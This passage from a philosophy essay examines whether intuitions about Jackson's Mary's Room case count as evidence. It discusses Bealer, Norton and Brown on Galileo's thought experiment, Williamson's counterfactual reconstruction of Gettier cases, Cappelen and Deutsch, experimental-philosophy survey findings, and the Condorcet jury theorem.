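If intuitions are evidence about the nature of experience itself, as Bealer holds, then an intuition that experience could exist without anything physical, or the physical without experience, could count against physicalism without a theory of concepts. But the judgement about Mary is about what she knows, and Bealer argues in *Mental Properties* (Bealer, 1994) that this makes the knowledge argument invalid. He compares Mary to someone who is certain that every computable function is computable, but not that every computable function is recursive. Being computable is the same thing as being recursive, a technical notion from mathematical logic, so the person is ignorant of a definition, not of a second property. A physicalist can say that Mary lacks a scientific definition of seeing red in the same way, and that she couldn't have grasped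 it fully without the experience.

Bealer himself opposed the theory he was protecting. In the same paper he argued that pain can't be identical to the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres philosophers traditionally use as their example. Suppose that anything with C-fibres must have parts made of at least 74,985,263 smaller, nonconscious parts that work together. It seems possible for a creature to feel pain without anything so complicated inside it. If that is possible, pain and the firing of C-fibres are different properties. Bealer thought nearly everybody would share this intuition, and he found it as vivid as the ones philosophers rely on in Gettier's cases. He acknowledged that his conclusions were compatible with some kinds of functionalism, and with the view that physical properties are sufficient for mental ones.

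So a philosopher can trust intuitions as much as anyone, use them to attack the identity of pain with a brain state, and still think that the Mary case proves nothing. Defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't go straight from what Mary knows to what exists, because it includes the premise about a priori entailment. But that premise needs its own support, and it is much less intuitive than the claim that Mary would learn something.

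### Cummins's calibration objection

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, accepts that philosophers treat intuitions roughly as scientists treat observations. They build a theory to fit the data, dismiss a few awkward results as errors, and change the theory when there are too many to dismiss. Our confidence in a scientific theory depends partly on our confidence in the observations. Someone who doubts a telescope can point it at a distant sign, then walk over and read it. Cummins argues that we have no comparable way to check philosophical intuitions, so we should "dismiss philosophical intuition as epistemologically valueless".

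The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely grants that we have no independent check on intuitions about cases. We don't use our senses to find out whether a person in an imaginary case has knowledge, or whether an imaginary creature is conscious. But the encyclopedia rejects the demand for such a check. If we may trust a source only after checking it against a different one, we must check the second against a third, and so on forever. You can compare your memory of last summer with your diary, but only by trusting your eyes and your memory of having kept the diary honestly. The demand would rule out perception and memory too, so it can't show that anything is especially wrong with intuition.

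This reply defeats the demand as Cummins made it, but a more modest demand survives. We can't test perception as a whole without relying on it, but we can test sight against touch, and today's observations against yesterday's predictions. Perception could fail either test, and that it usually passes is a reason to trust it. Some intuitions pass similar tests. A child who finds it obvious that seven and five make twelve can check by counting beans, and a student who finds De Morgan's law obvious can check it against the four combinations of true and false.

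Intuitions about what an imaginary person knows are harder to test. We can compare them with each other and with other people's, as Bealer recommends, and with how we treat real people who make similar lucky guesses and later go wrong. We can't make the last comparison for Mary, because nobody has ever had complete physical knowledge of anything, so we can only check whether people agree. Critics such as Cummins and Jonathan Weinberg worry that theories resting on uncheckable intuitions might only reflect quirks of the human mind, and agreement can't rule this out, because everybody might share the same quirks. Irikefe argues that philosophers needn't conclude from this that they lack most of the knowledge they claim to have gained from imagined cases. That seems right for the driver among the poodles, because we have all met mistakes of that kind.

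## The view that arguments, not intuitions, do the work

Nobody can check philosophical intuitions, but this matters only if philosophers rely on them. Several philosophers think they don't, or needn't, because a verdict on an imagined case is the conclusion of an argument, and anyone can check an argument's premises and steps. Thought experiments in physics are a good place to start, because there we can also find out whether the conclusion was true.

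### Galileo's falling stones

Galileo understood Aristotle to say that a stone ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast. He gives a short refutation of this in his dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), in a passage reprinted in Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Suppose a large stone that falls with a speed of eight is tied to a small one that falls with a speed of four. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall with a speed of less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so on Aristotle's theory it should fall with a speed of more than eight. These two results contradict each other, and Galileo concluded that large and small bodies fall at the same speed if they have the same specific gravity, meaning the same weight for their volume.

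Galileo's thought experiment seems to tell us something about how stones fall, though nobody has to drop one to follow it. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science James Robert Brown argues that it gives us direct insight into a law of nature. He says experience can't have supplied the new theory, since nobody made a new observation between giving up Aristotle's theory and accepting Galileo's. He thinks logic can't have supplied it either. Things might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour, and then tying two red things together would produce no contradiction, because the pair is no redder than its parts. Brown takes laws of nature to be relations between abstract properties. He says that in a few thought experiments we perceive such a relation with the mind's eye, much as the logician Kurt Gödel thought we perceive mathematical objects.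 On his view, this kind of perception can be mistaken, just as eyesight can.

Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that a thought experiment is an argument in the form of a story. He holds that thinking can only transform what we already know, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the premises and the reasoning. Some details of the story don't affect the conclusion, such as whether the elevator in Einstein's thought experiment is wood or steel. Norton knows of no thought experiment in science that he couldn't rewrite as an argument.

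Rewriting Galileo's case as an argument brings out a hidden premise. According to El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo’s Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, Norton thinks the failure of Aristotle's theory implies that all bodies fall alike only if we assume that a body's speed depends on its weight alone. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, describes a case where that assumption fails: a gold nugget tied to a parachute of thin gold leaf falls more slowly than the nugget would alone. This is no contradiction, because the pair isn't shaped like a single heavier nugget. The assumption is a claim about the world, roughly true of stones in air but false of feathers.

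Galileo's own history also counts against Brown. Palmieri (2005), in *Spuntar lo scoglio più duro*, shows that Galileo had already used the argument in the 1590s. He considered it conclusive only for bodies of the same specific gravity, and he believed at the time that lead would fall faster than wood in a vacuum because its specific gravity is greater. If the tied stones had let him see the law that all bodies fall alike in a vacuum, he would hardly have gone on denying it. Brown could answer that Galileo saw only part of the law, but then it is hard to see how anyone could tell which part.

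Brown has a better objection, which is that being able to rewrite a thought experiment as an argument doesn't prove that it was one. If the person we judge to be the bigger of two always turned out to contain more molecules, it wouldn't follow that we judge size by counting molecules. Brown also discusses a diagram that shows at a glance that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n²/2 + n/2. A standard proof of this uses mathematical induction, but when he asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the diagram, only about half say yes.

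This is a fair point about how people think, but it is a weaker objection to Norton's claim about what makes a conclusion trustworthy, because thought experiments can contradict each other. Norton describes a helicopter rotor whose lift stays the same if we double its size and halve its speed. Repeating this forever gives an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift. But a rotor at rest produces no lift at any size, so if we start with one and keep doubling it, we get an infinitely large rotor at rest with no lift. At least one of these thought experiments must contain a mistake. When an argument fails, we know to look for a false premise or a bad step, and we know that ordinary eyesight fails in weak light or when something covers our eyes, but Brown can offer no comparable account of how the mind's eye fails.

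Jackson's story and Dennett's are a pair of this kind. Mary discovers how a colour looks in Jackson's ending, but already knows in Dennett's. Norton discusses only science, though he expects his account to apply more widely. On that account, we should look for the premise on which the two endings differ. Here they differ on whether someone could work out how a colour looks from complete physical knowledge, and neither story contains a reason for its answer.

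We can argue from ordinary experience for Jackson's conclusion that Mary learns something when she first sees colour. As far as anybody knows, no one has ever learned how an unfamiliar colour looks by reading about it, so Mary wouldn't either. This is a respectable inductive argument, and it may well be why the conclusion seems so natural. But everyone we are generalising from knew only a tiny part of what Mary knows, and this is the weakness Dennett attacks.

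### Williamson's reconstruction

It is less clear what argument Gettier's story about Smith and the ten coins could be, since it does not end in a contradiction as Galileo's does. Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, holds that we judge such cases using our general ability to handle counterfactual conditionals, which are claims about what would have been true if something else had been true. We use this ability every day, for instance when we say that the milk would have gone sour if we had left it out. That judgment depends partly on what we know about milk, and Williamson similarly denies that verdicts on imagined cases are purely a priori or come from a special faculty of rational intuition.

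He sets out Gettier's reasoning as an argument with two premises. A Harvard seminar handout, *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), defines the three terms he needs, abbreviated here as K, J and G. K(s, q) means that person s knows proposition q, J(s, q) that s has a justified true belief in q, and G(s, q) that s is related to q as the person in Gettier's story is related to what he believes. ◊ means "possibly", and □→ means "if it were that ..., it would be that ...". ∃ means "some", ∀ means "every", ⊃ means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not".

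1. ◊∃s∃q G(s, q). Somebody could be in Smith's position.
2. ∃s∃q G(s, q) □→ ∀s∀q (G(s, q) ⊃ (J(s, q) & ¬K(s, q))). If somebody were, then anybody in that position would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. ◊∃s∃q (J(s, q) & ¬K(s, q)). Therefore, there could be justified true belief without knowledge.

The conclusion contradicts the old definition of knowledge, and no step appeals to an intuition. The verdict on Smith is the second premise. *Counterfactuals and Intuitions* (2005) explains why Williamson put this premise in terms of what *would* be so and not what *must* be so. Any story leaves things out, and Gettier's doesn't rule out that Smith has also secretly learned that he will get the job and has counted the coins in his own pocket. Smith would then know after all, so it is false that everyone who fits the text must lack knowledge. But readers don't take the story that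 way, just as they don't suppose that the milk was in a freezer.

But what would be so depends on what is actually so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a real person happens to fit Gettier's text in an odd way and does know, the second premise is false and Gettier's case is no counterexample. Nobody can confidently rule out such a person. Williamson (2009), in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, reports Jonathan Ichikawa's complaint that this makes the thought experiment seem more vulnerable to chance facts than it is. The complaint seems right, since no epistemologist would return to the old definition of knowledge on learning that such a person exists.

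Williamson considered claiming only that the second premise is *possibly* true, which would still yield the conclusion in standard modal logic, but he rejected it. Geddes proposed a different repair in *Judgements about Thought Experiments* (2018). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Intuition* describes it, his premise says that if somebody were in Smith's position, then *normally* he would have a justified true belief without knowledge. The man in Ohio is not a normal instance, so he no longer counts against the premise. This version also seems closer to how people read stories.

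### The same argument about Mary

We can treat Mary in the same way. Let MC(x) mean that x knows every physical fact about colour vision and now sees red, having never seen colour before. Let L(x) mean that x learns a fact about other people's experiences that x's physical knowledge had left out.

1. ◊∃x MC(x). Somebody could be in Mary's position.
2. ∃x MC(x) □→ ∀x (MC(x) ⊃ L(x)). If somebody were, then anybody in that position would learn such a fact.
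3. ◊∃x (MC(x) & L(x)). Therefore, somebody could have complete physical knowledge of colour vision and still learn such a fact.

The first premise is fairly safe, at least if we follow Byrne and limit Mary's knowledge to the physical facts that determine how people see colours. The argument depends almost entirely on the second, which our everyday abilities only partly support. We have plenty of practice in predicting how people react when they first see or taste something, so we can be fairly confident that Mary would say something like "So that's what red looks like." But we have no such practice in telling whether she gained a fact, an ability or an acquaintance with a colour. Lewis, Conee and Jackson could all make the same prediction about her behaviour while disagreeing about which of these she gained.

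The conclusion is also too weak for Jackson's purpose. Gettier needed only one possible counterexample, but physicalism is a claim about the actual world, and many physicalists accept that there could have been non-physical facts. They can therefore accept that Mary would learn such a fact in a world full of spirits. The argument also needs the premise that the people Mary learns about are like us. They must have our kind of bodies and brains, under our laws of nature, and their experiences must be related to their brains as ours are. Only then would a fact she had missed about them also be a fact about us that physics leaves out.

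The argument about Mary therefore needs the dependence on the actual world that caused trouble for Williamson's version of Gettier, but here that dependence creates a different problem. If physicalism is true, a world like ours with Mary added is also purely physical. She might still gain a new way of thinking about red, but she would have no new fact to learn, so the second premise would be false. If dualism is true, the premise may well be true. Someone who evaluates it in the everyday way, by adding Mary to the world as he takes it to be, will rely on his opinion of physicalism. A physicalist and a dualist could then reach opposite verdicts without either reasoning badly, and neither verdict would give the other a reason to change his mind.

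The verdict can count as independent evidence only if people reach it in some other way. Perhaps they do, since Jackson is still drawn to his old verdict although he no longer believes it. If so, he doesn't reach it simply by ordinary reasoning from his beliefs about the world, and we still need to ask what produces it.

### Cappelen and Deutsch on what philosophers do

Herman Cappelen's *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) and Max Deutsch's *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) deny that philosophers in practice treat intuitions as evidence. Both go back to famous texts and point out that the verdicts in them come with reasons. If they are right, people who survey the public about imagined cases to show that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable have misunderstood what philosophers do.

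In *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, Cappelen considers eight ways to describe what these surveys are supposed to test or show without using the word "intuition", which he regards as hopelessly unclear. One refers to snap judgements about cases, and another to judgements based only on a grasp of the concepts. He argues that philosophers' published verdicts are neither.

His example is a case by the epistemologist Stewart Cohen. Two travellers at Los Angeles airport overhear a passenger say that he knows from his itinerary that the flight stops in Chicago. The travellers have a very important meeting there. They realise that the itinerary could contain a misprint, agree that the passenger doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline. Cohen reasons about who is right instead of simply announcing an answer. He points out that if the passenger does know, the travellers could rely on the same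 itinerary, so they ought to say that they know the plane stops in Chicago but need to check further. That sounds wrong to Cohen, and he considers other answers before reaching a tentative conclusion.

Cappelen is right that this is nothing like answering a multiple-choice question. Yet when Cohen explains what is wrong with the travellers' odd remark, he writes, "To my ear, it is hard to make sense of that claim." Many philosophers would call that an intuition. Cohen has given an argument, but one of its premises is a report of how a sentence strikes him, so he still relies on an intuition, though about the sentence rather than the case. Cappelen could answer that Cohen doesn't treat this intuition as conclusive, which is true, but evidence doesn't have to be conclusive.

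Jackson's papers fit the claim less well. In 1982 he wrote that it seemed obvious that Mary would learn something, without giving the kind of reason Cohen gives. Most of the reasons he did offer, then and in 1986, bear on other questions. He uses what Mary would say on seeing red to argue that she hadn't merely failed to draw a conclusion, and her worry about other minds to argue that she gains more than abilities. The excitement of people who receive Fred's colour vision supports the verdict on Mary only indirectly, by supporting a similar verdict on a similar case.

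Each of these reasons starts from a judgement about what somebody in the story would say, think or feel. Readers who already agree that Mary learns something may find them helpful, but those who think, as Dennett does, that she would recognise the colours at once will reject them along with the original verdict, because they will expect her to say she had worked it all out. Jackson's reasons rest on the unargued claim that no amount of physical information would tell Mary how red looks, which is what Dennett wanted him to prove.

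Alter's argument that physics describes only structure does give a reason for that claim, and it is the version of the knowledge argument that depends least on Mary. It supports Cappelen and Deutsch's view as advice about how to do philosophy, since it makes a stronger case for dualism than the verdict about Mary did. But it doesn't support their view as an account of how philosophers have argued, because "Epiphenomenal Qualia," the paper that made Mary famous, didn't use it.

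### Replies to Cappelen and Deutsch

Malmgren reviewed Cappelen's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and thought that he had refuted certain theories about intuitions but had not shown that intuitions don't exist. Cappelen looked in philosophers' texts for judgements with certain features, such as a distinctive feeling of truth or being a starting point that needs no support, and found none. Malmgren replies that these features belong to disputed theories of what intuitions are. She would identify intuitions by example instead, starting with the judgement that Smith has a justified true belief but doesn't know, and leave open what sort of mental state that is. She also questions why giving an argument for a claim should show that the claim didn't seem true beforehand. People often look for reasons for what already seems true to them, and it would be surprising if philosophers never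 did.

Nevin Climenhaga argued in 2018 that the best explanation of how philosophers behave is that they treat intuitions as evidence. For instance, they often try to explain why an intuition that conflicts with their theory would seem true even if it were false. Jackson did this at length in *Mind and Illusion*. If the intuition about Mary had never been evidence, he would have had nothing to explain away. Cappelen could say that Jackson was only trying to persuade readers who shared the intuition, but Jackson had found it persuasive himself.

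Andow (2021), in *If Philosophers Aren’t Using Intuitions as Evidence, What Are They Doing?*, supports those who deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. He lists habits that seem to show that they do. Philosophers discuss case after case, point out that a theory respects what people naturally want to say, and count counterintuitive results against a theory. Andow suggests that these habits might only help people explain their views to one another. He imagines people who do something like philosophy but never try to justify anything, and thinks they would still have a use for these habits. He doesn't claim that this is the best account of real philosophers, only that the deniers can explain the habits this way.

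Mary's story could serve as an illustration. It conveys far better than a definition does what dualists mean when they say that physics leaves something out, and a physicalist might tell it to students for that reason. But Jackson introduced the story to persuade people, and a clear explanation of a view is not in itself a reason to accept it.

### Do arguments change people's verdicts?

If arguments never affected people's verdicts about imagined cases, it would be hard to believe that those verdicts rest on arguments. In 2017, Wysocki tested this with a case made famous by Bertrand Russell, in which a man reads the correct time from a stopped clock. People in four countries read an argument that the man knows the time, an argument that he doesn't, or no argument. Wysocki reported no significant difference in their answers.

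But one of Wysocki's arguments was poor. Participants read that the man knows it is noon because his belief is true, and that the belief might help him catch a train. In 2023, experimenters repeated the English version of the study online with 740 people, in four groups of 185, and gave one group a better argument, that the man's belief was true and rested on strong evidence because he saw the clock in bright daylight and town-hall clocks are usually reliable. Of those who read no argument, 17% said that he really knew the time, compared with 11% of those who read the argument against knowledge and 18% of those who read the argument about the train. These differences were again not significant. Of those who read the better argument, 25% said that he knew, significantly more than with no argument.

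A second experiment, with 1,665 people, used three cases: the stopped clock, a waiter and a worried husband. The waiter receives a genuine ten-dollar note in a district where, unknown to anyone, most notes are fake. The husband correctly believes that his wife is in hospital, but he believes it because a different hospital has told him about another woman with the same name. Participants read each case as a conversation in which Tom describes it and Jill either argues that the person knows, argues that he doesn't, or gives no argument and says she is in a hurry. Across the three cases, 66% attributed knowledge after an argument for it, 54% after no argument and 44% after an argument against it.

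With no argument, 81% said the waiter knew he had received ten dollars, contrary to the textbook verdict. In the clock and husband cases, 45% and 36% attributed knowledge. Jill's argument against knowledge significantly affected only the verdict on the waiter.

These results help Cappelen and Deutsch because they show that arguments can clearly affect verdicts, but they are much weaker evidence that published verdicts rest on arguments. The participants had probably never thought about the cases before, whereas philosophers come to famous cases with settled opinions. Three-quarters of those who read the better argument about the clock still denied that the man knew the time. They may have relied on an intuition or on an argument of their own, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

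The experimenters chose cases with features that support opposing verdicts, and suspected that arguments would change verdicts less in clearer cases. They didn't test Mary's case, and it would be harder to write an argument for Jill to give about it. When Jill argues about the clock, she can point to something the story settles, such as the man's luck in looking up at the right moment. Jackson's story doesn't settle whether the look of red follows from the physical facts, so Jill would have to know something about completed science that she hasn't been told.

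## The view that judgements about unusual cases are unreliable

A critic can accept that judgements about cases are often good evidence, yet doubt them when a case is very unusual. People judge every day whether a colleague knows the time or a friend has heard the news, and they are usually right, but the abilities they use may not work on the stranger cases that philosophers invent. Mary's case is an obvious target, because no one like her has ever lived.

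### Changing the details

If Mary's story is an intuition pump, as Dennett said, we can try to find out what produces our reaction to it by changing the story and seeing whether the reaction changes. Ludwig (2016), in *Thought Experiments and Experimental Philosophy*, says that careful philosophers do this routinely, and borrows Douglas Hofstadter's phrase for it, "turning the knobs". A verdict is suspect if it depends on an irrelevant detail, such as a character's name, or if it stays the same when something relevant changes.

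The judgement about Mary passes some of these tests. It doesn't depend on the room or the tomato, since it seems just as natural to say that a blind or deaf scientist would be missing something. It also weakens when we replace red with something easier to describe, such as Dennett's triangle, or with a new shade of a familiar colour.

Mary's Room does less well when we change the subject of the lectures. If Mary studies ectoplasm, as in Churchland's version, or a finished parapsychology, as in Lewis's, she still seems not to know how red looks. If readers were responding to the limits of physics, their verdict ought to change when she studies something else. Jackson replied to Churchland, but readers may still be responding only to the difference between hearing about a colour and seeing it.

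We can also change how much Mary knows. Most readers would say that she wouldn't know how red looks if she had an ordinary neuroscience degree, and they say the same when she knows every physical fact. Jackson can say this is because more physical information doesn't help, while Dennett can say it is because readers imagined the same well-educated scientist both times. Both explanations predict the same answers, so we can't decide between them by changing this detail.

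A far-fetched story may also leave too much of its background undefined. Someone who grew up without colour might be unable to see it when she left the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that visual science might rule out a person like Mary, or allow her only with so many extra assumptions that we could not be sure we were conceiving of her. One way to repair the story is to suppose that she was born with black-and-white vision, which doctors later correct. The encyclopedia adds that present science doesn't rule out such a person, and that even if it did, a fact about human eyes would be a poor defence of physicalism.

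That seems right about Mary's eyes, but her mind is harder to judge. We have to suppose that she has mastered all of finished science, without being told how. If she would need a vastly larger memory, or ways of thinking no human has, our sense of what people can work out may be a poor guide to what she could work out.

### Features that normally go together

Edouard Machery is one of the founders of experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study people's judgements about cases. In his book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he argues that people can't answer philosophically interesting questions about what is necessarily true. He recommends that philosophers give up much of metaphysics, epistemology, moral philosophy and the philosophy of mind, and study people's concepts instead. In *Experimental Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds*, Symons (2019) agrees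 that unusual cases are risky but thinks these conclusions go well beyond what the experiments support.

Philosophers design their cases to separate things that usually occur together. A belief based on good evidence is usually true for reasons connected to that evidence, for example, but in Gettier's case, Smith's belief about the ten coins is true for reasons unrelated to his evidence. Philosophers also have to rule out sensible alternatives to the choice they want to test. When teachers describe a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one, students suggest shouting a warning or tampering with the track. The teacher adds details until only the moral choice is left, which also removes most of what normally guides the students' judgements.

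Psychologists have found that people reason worse in unfamiliar settings. Peter Wason showed in the 1960s that people struggle with simple logical inferences in such settings, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even mathematically trained people misjudge probabilities in some artificial ones. Symons warns against concluding that these people don't understand logic or probability, since they reason well about both in many other settings. He thinks they make mistakes because people in strange situations fall back on habits that suit normal ones.

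Mary's story separates knowing about colour vision from having seen colours. Almost everyone who knows a great deal about colour vision has seen colours, so we have had little practice in judging how much of our knowledge of red comes from seeing it and how much we could have got in other ways. We naturally fall back on assuming that anyone who hasn't seen a colour doesn't know how it looks. This assumption works well for the people we have met, but it may not hold for Mary.

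A case can be unusual without being hard to judge. Nobody has encountered most thousand-digit numbers, but we can tell whether one is even by looking at its last digit. A critic therefore has to show that the unusual feature of a case affects our ability to judge it. This is doubtful in Gettier's case, because we often meet people who are right by luck. The objection is stronger in Mary's case, because the feature that makes her unusual, her complete physical knowledge, is also what we have to assess.

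### Rules of thumb

Williamson has more confidence than Machery in our ability to judge imagined cases, but he too thinks it can mislead us. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), he argues that many case judgements come from heuristics, which are quick and easy ways of answering a question that are usually, but not always, right. As he explains in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, people are often unaware that they are using a heuristic, so its answers can seem obvious to them.

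One of Williamson's examples is the rule that small differences don't matter. Suppose you read that a woman was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him. You assume she was still in London when she slapped him. Such assumptions are almost always safe, and nobody could manage without them. But if a single step never took anyone out of London, nobody could walk out of it. Williamson thinks the same rule makes it seem obvious that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

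The rule could easily affect our judgement about Mary. If she doesn't know how red looks after a thousand lectures, it is hard to believe that one more would tell her, and we can repeat this thought until she has heard them all. But the feeling that one more lecture wouldn't help is a poor reason to think that all of them together wouldn't. The lectures might still fail, just as adding one to a finite number never gives an infinite number, however often you do it.

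Williamson also suggests that we may assume by default that other people know the facts, and keep track only of what prevents a particular person from knowing them. This would save us from having to model everyone else's mind in full. Jackson's story gives Mary a vivid obstacle, since she is shut in a room and everything red is outside it. Readers who use this rule will readily conclude that she is missing some knowledge. But the room prevents her from *seeing* red, and it takes an argument to show that it also prevents her from knowing a fact.

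This does not make Williamson a sceptic. Vision relies on heuristics too, which is why there are visual illusions, but we still learn a great deal by looking. He wants philosophers to treat case judgements as scientists treat data, and to expect some of them to be wrong. Otherwise they risk overfitting, which means complicating a theory to match every data point, including the mistaken ones. Such theories tend to predict new data badly.

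By this standard, the old-fact view looks a little suspicious. Its defenders have proposed demonstrative, recognitional and quotational concepts, and revised some of these proposals several times, largely to reconcile physicalism with the judgement that Mary learns something. Dualists who rely on Mary make a larger addition, a whole class of non-physical properties, to accommodate the same judgement. If that judgement is mistaken, both sides have been overfitting. But we need a reason to think it is mistaken, because rejecting a sound judgement would be no better than overfitting. With heaps, we know that something has gone wrong because the rule leads to a contradiction. The judgement about Mary doesn't lead to a contradiction by itself, and conflicts only with certain theories.

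Heuristics this useful are probably much the same everywhere, so people in every country might make the same mistakes. Williamson therefore distinguishes his worry from that of the first experimental philosophers, who looked for disagreement between groups.

### What surveys have found

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people from different cultural backgrounds gave different answers about cases like Gettier's. This was alarming because philosophers' verdicts would be poor evidence about knowledge if they depended on where the philosophers grew up. But Ludwig lists several failed attempts to reproduce the early results about knowledge, including one by Jennifer Nagel and two colleagues in 2013 and one by Hamid Seyedsayamdost in 2015.

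There is better evidence that the order of the cases can affect people's judgements. Symons gives the example of two trolley cases, one in which you can divert the trolley and another in which you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge. People's answers to each depend partly on which they read first. The order can't affect what is right, so at least some of these answers depend on something irrelevant.

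In 2019, the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that judgements about cases vary surprisingly little between groups. He cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants, and called the results "downright shocking". He suggested that the abilities behind these judgements might be partly innate. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused him of cherry-picking. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, published on Daily Nous, they say they found 90 studies reporting differences between groups, with more than 75,000 participants.

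These totals are less conclusive than either side suggests, because the two sides are counting different things. Knobe mainly argues that an effect found in one group usually appears in others. Stich and Machery list studies in which groups differed in some respect. Suppose 80% of one group and 65% of another say Smith lacks knowledge. Knobe could count this as agreement, since most people in both groups give the same answer, and Stich and Machery could count it as a difference.

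Some studies provide evidence for both sides. Knobe cites a 2015 study by James Beebe and colleagues because people in different cultures had similar views about whether moral claims are objective. Stich and Machery point out that the same study found differences between age groups. They also cite a study of moral judgements with 8,778 participants for a difference between men and women, although its title describes the judgements as "robust" across gender, education, politics and religion. In a sample that large, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

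They also list a 2017 study of Gettier's cases by Machery and 46 co-authors, with 2,230 participants from South America to Asia. They cite it for differences related to personality, age and reflectiveness rather than culture, which fits the failure to reproduce the 2001 result. Judgements about other cases do seem to differ between cultures. The list includes a study of 2,426 people on the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. Whether judgements vary therefore depends on the case, and we can infer little about Mary's case from agreement about Gettier's.

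Philosophers may be one of the unusual groups. In two experiments published in 2020, with 1,174 and 947 participants, Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from academics in every other field. The finding doesn't show whether training makes philosophers better at judging such cases or only teaches them to agree with one another.

### What people say about Mary

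When Jackson looked for premises that would seem obvious to as many people as possible, he was guessing how other people would react. Philosophers are not always good at this. One example is the assumption, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*, that ordinary people naturally see free will as incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In 2006, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that people tended to say someone in a deterministic world could steal a necklace of his own free will, though later researchers have disputed what this shows.

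*Who knows what Mary knew?* (Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, 2022) reports that 82.1% of participants from the general US population agreed with Jackson about Mary. This is good evidence that his reaction is not peculiar to philosophers, at least in the United States.

What the respondents meant is less clear. When people say that somebody knows what it is like to give birth, they usually imply that she has done it. Ludwig warns that survey respondents may react to what a sentence suggests in conversation rather than to what it literally says. Some may have said that Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red because she hasn't seen it, without considering what she could work out. So we can't infer from the 82.1% figure how many thought that she was missing a fact, or how many thought that the fact was not physical.

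Ordinary people may not think of seeing red as philosophers do. Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* describes a 2010 study in which Justin Sytsma and Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers about robots. Most philosophers denied that a robot could see red or feel pain. Non-philosophers also tended to deny that it could feel pain, but generally agreed that it could see red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' concept of conscious experience. Critics replied that people may have taken "seeing red" to mean only detecting red, as a camera might. Either way, a member of the public who answers a question about seeing red may not be thinking about qualia.

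Díaz asked people about physicalism more directly, using pain. In one study, 58 people read that every experience of pain involves activity in a particular region of the brain, and that every sample of water consists of H2O. They then rated how much they agreed that the feeling of pain is just this brain activity and that water is just H2O. Most (79%) agreed with the claim about pain, and the average ratings for the two claims did not differ significantly. In a second study, with 64 people, Díaz gave some participants less of this information or none. Overall, 77% still agreed with the claim about pain, though ratings were higher for the claim about water.

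Together, these results make it harder to use public opinion to support Jackson's conclusion. If 82% of a population say that Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red and 77% say that the feeling of pain is just brain activity, then at least 59% must say both. The surveys asked different people about different experiences, so the 59% figure is only a rough indication, but it suggests that many people who share Jackson's judgement about Mary don't see it as a reason to reject physicalism. Most of them have probably never considered how the two answers fit together, so it would also be rash to count them as supporters of the old-fact view.

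Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, asked what sort of change people think Mary undergoes. In one experiment, 57 participants read either about Mary seeing a red rose for the first time or about Susan, a painter with a perfect feel for mixing reds who takes a crash course in the science of colour. Participants rated Mary's first sight of red, but not Susan's new knowledge, as transformative, and thought Mary's experience was more likely to show up in a brain scan.

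Two further experiments compared a rose that Mary clearly sees with one flashed too briefly for her to notice. Participants again thought that the conscious experience was more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. So they don't seem to imagine that the experience leaves her brain unchanged. That doesn't make them physicalists, because an epiphenomenalist would also expect her brain to differ between the two cases. And calling an experience transformative doesn't mean that it teaches you a fact. Moving to another country can be transformative even if you have already read everything about it.

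### How far agreement supports truth

Ludwig uses a mathematical result, the Condorcet jury theorem, to explain when we should trust a majority. Suppose that an odd number of people, N, each choose independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each person has the same probability p of choosing correctly. The probability that the majority is right is

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms for every k greater than N/2,

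where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N. If p is more than one half, P(N) rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is less than one half, it falls towards 0. Thirteen people who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority more than 99% of the time. With 95 people, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

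A large group therefore magnifies whatever tendency its members have, good or bad. Going by the survey, people have about an 82% chance of getting such a case right if the judgement about Mary is correct, and about an 18% chance if it is incorrect. Surveying more people would make these figures more precise but wouldn't show which one applies. The theorem also assumes that people judge independently. Ludwig notes that mathematicians have extended it to many cases where judgements are correlated, but the extensions still require people to have some tendency to be right. If everyone relies on the same heuristic, and it fails for Mary, the majority will be wrong however large the sample.

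Majorities do make mistakes of this kind. Many people believe that after a run of heads a fair coin is more likely to land tails, and researchers who studied 18 hours of security video from a casino in Reno found roulette players betting in the same way. We know the players were wrong because we can work out the probabilities ourselves. Ludwig concludes that to find out whether people tend to be right about a case, we normally have to know the correct verdict already, in which case we don't need the survey.

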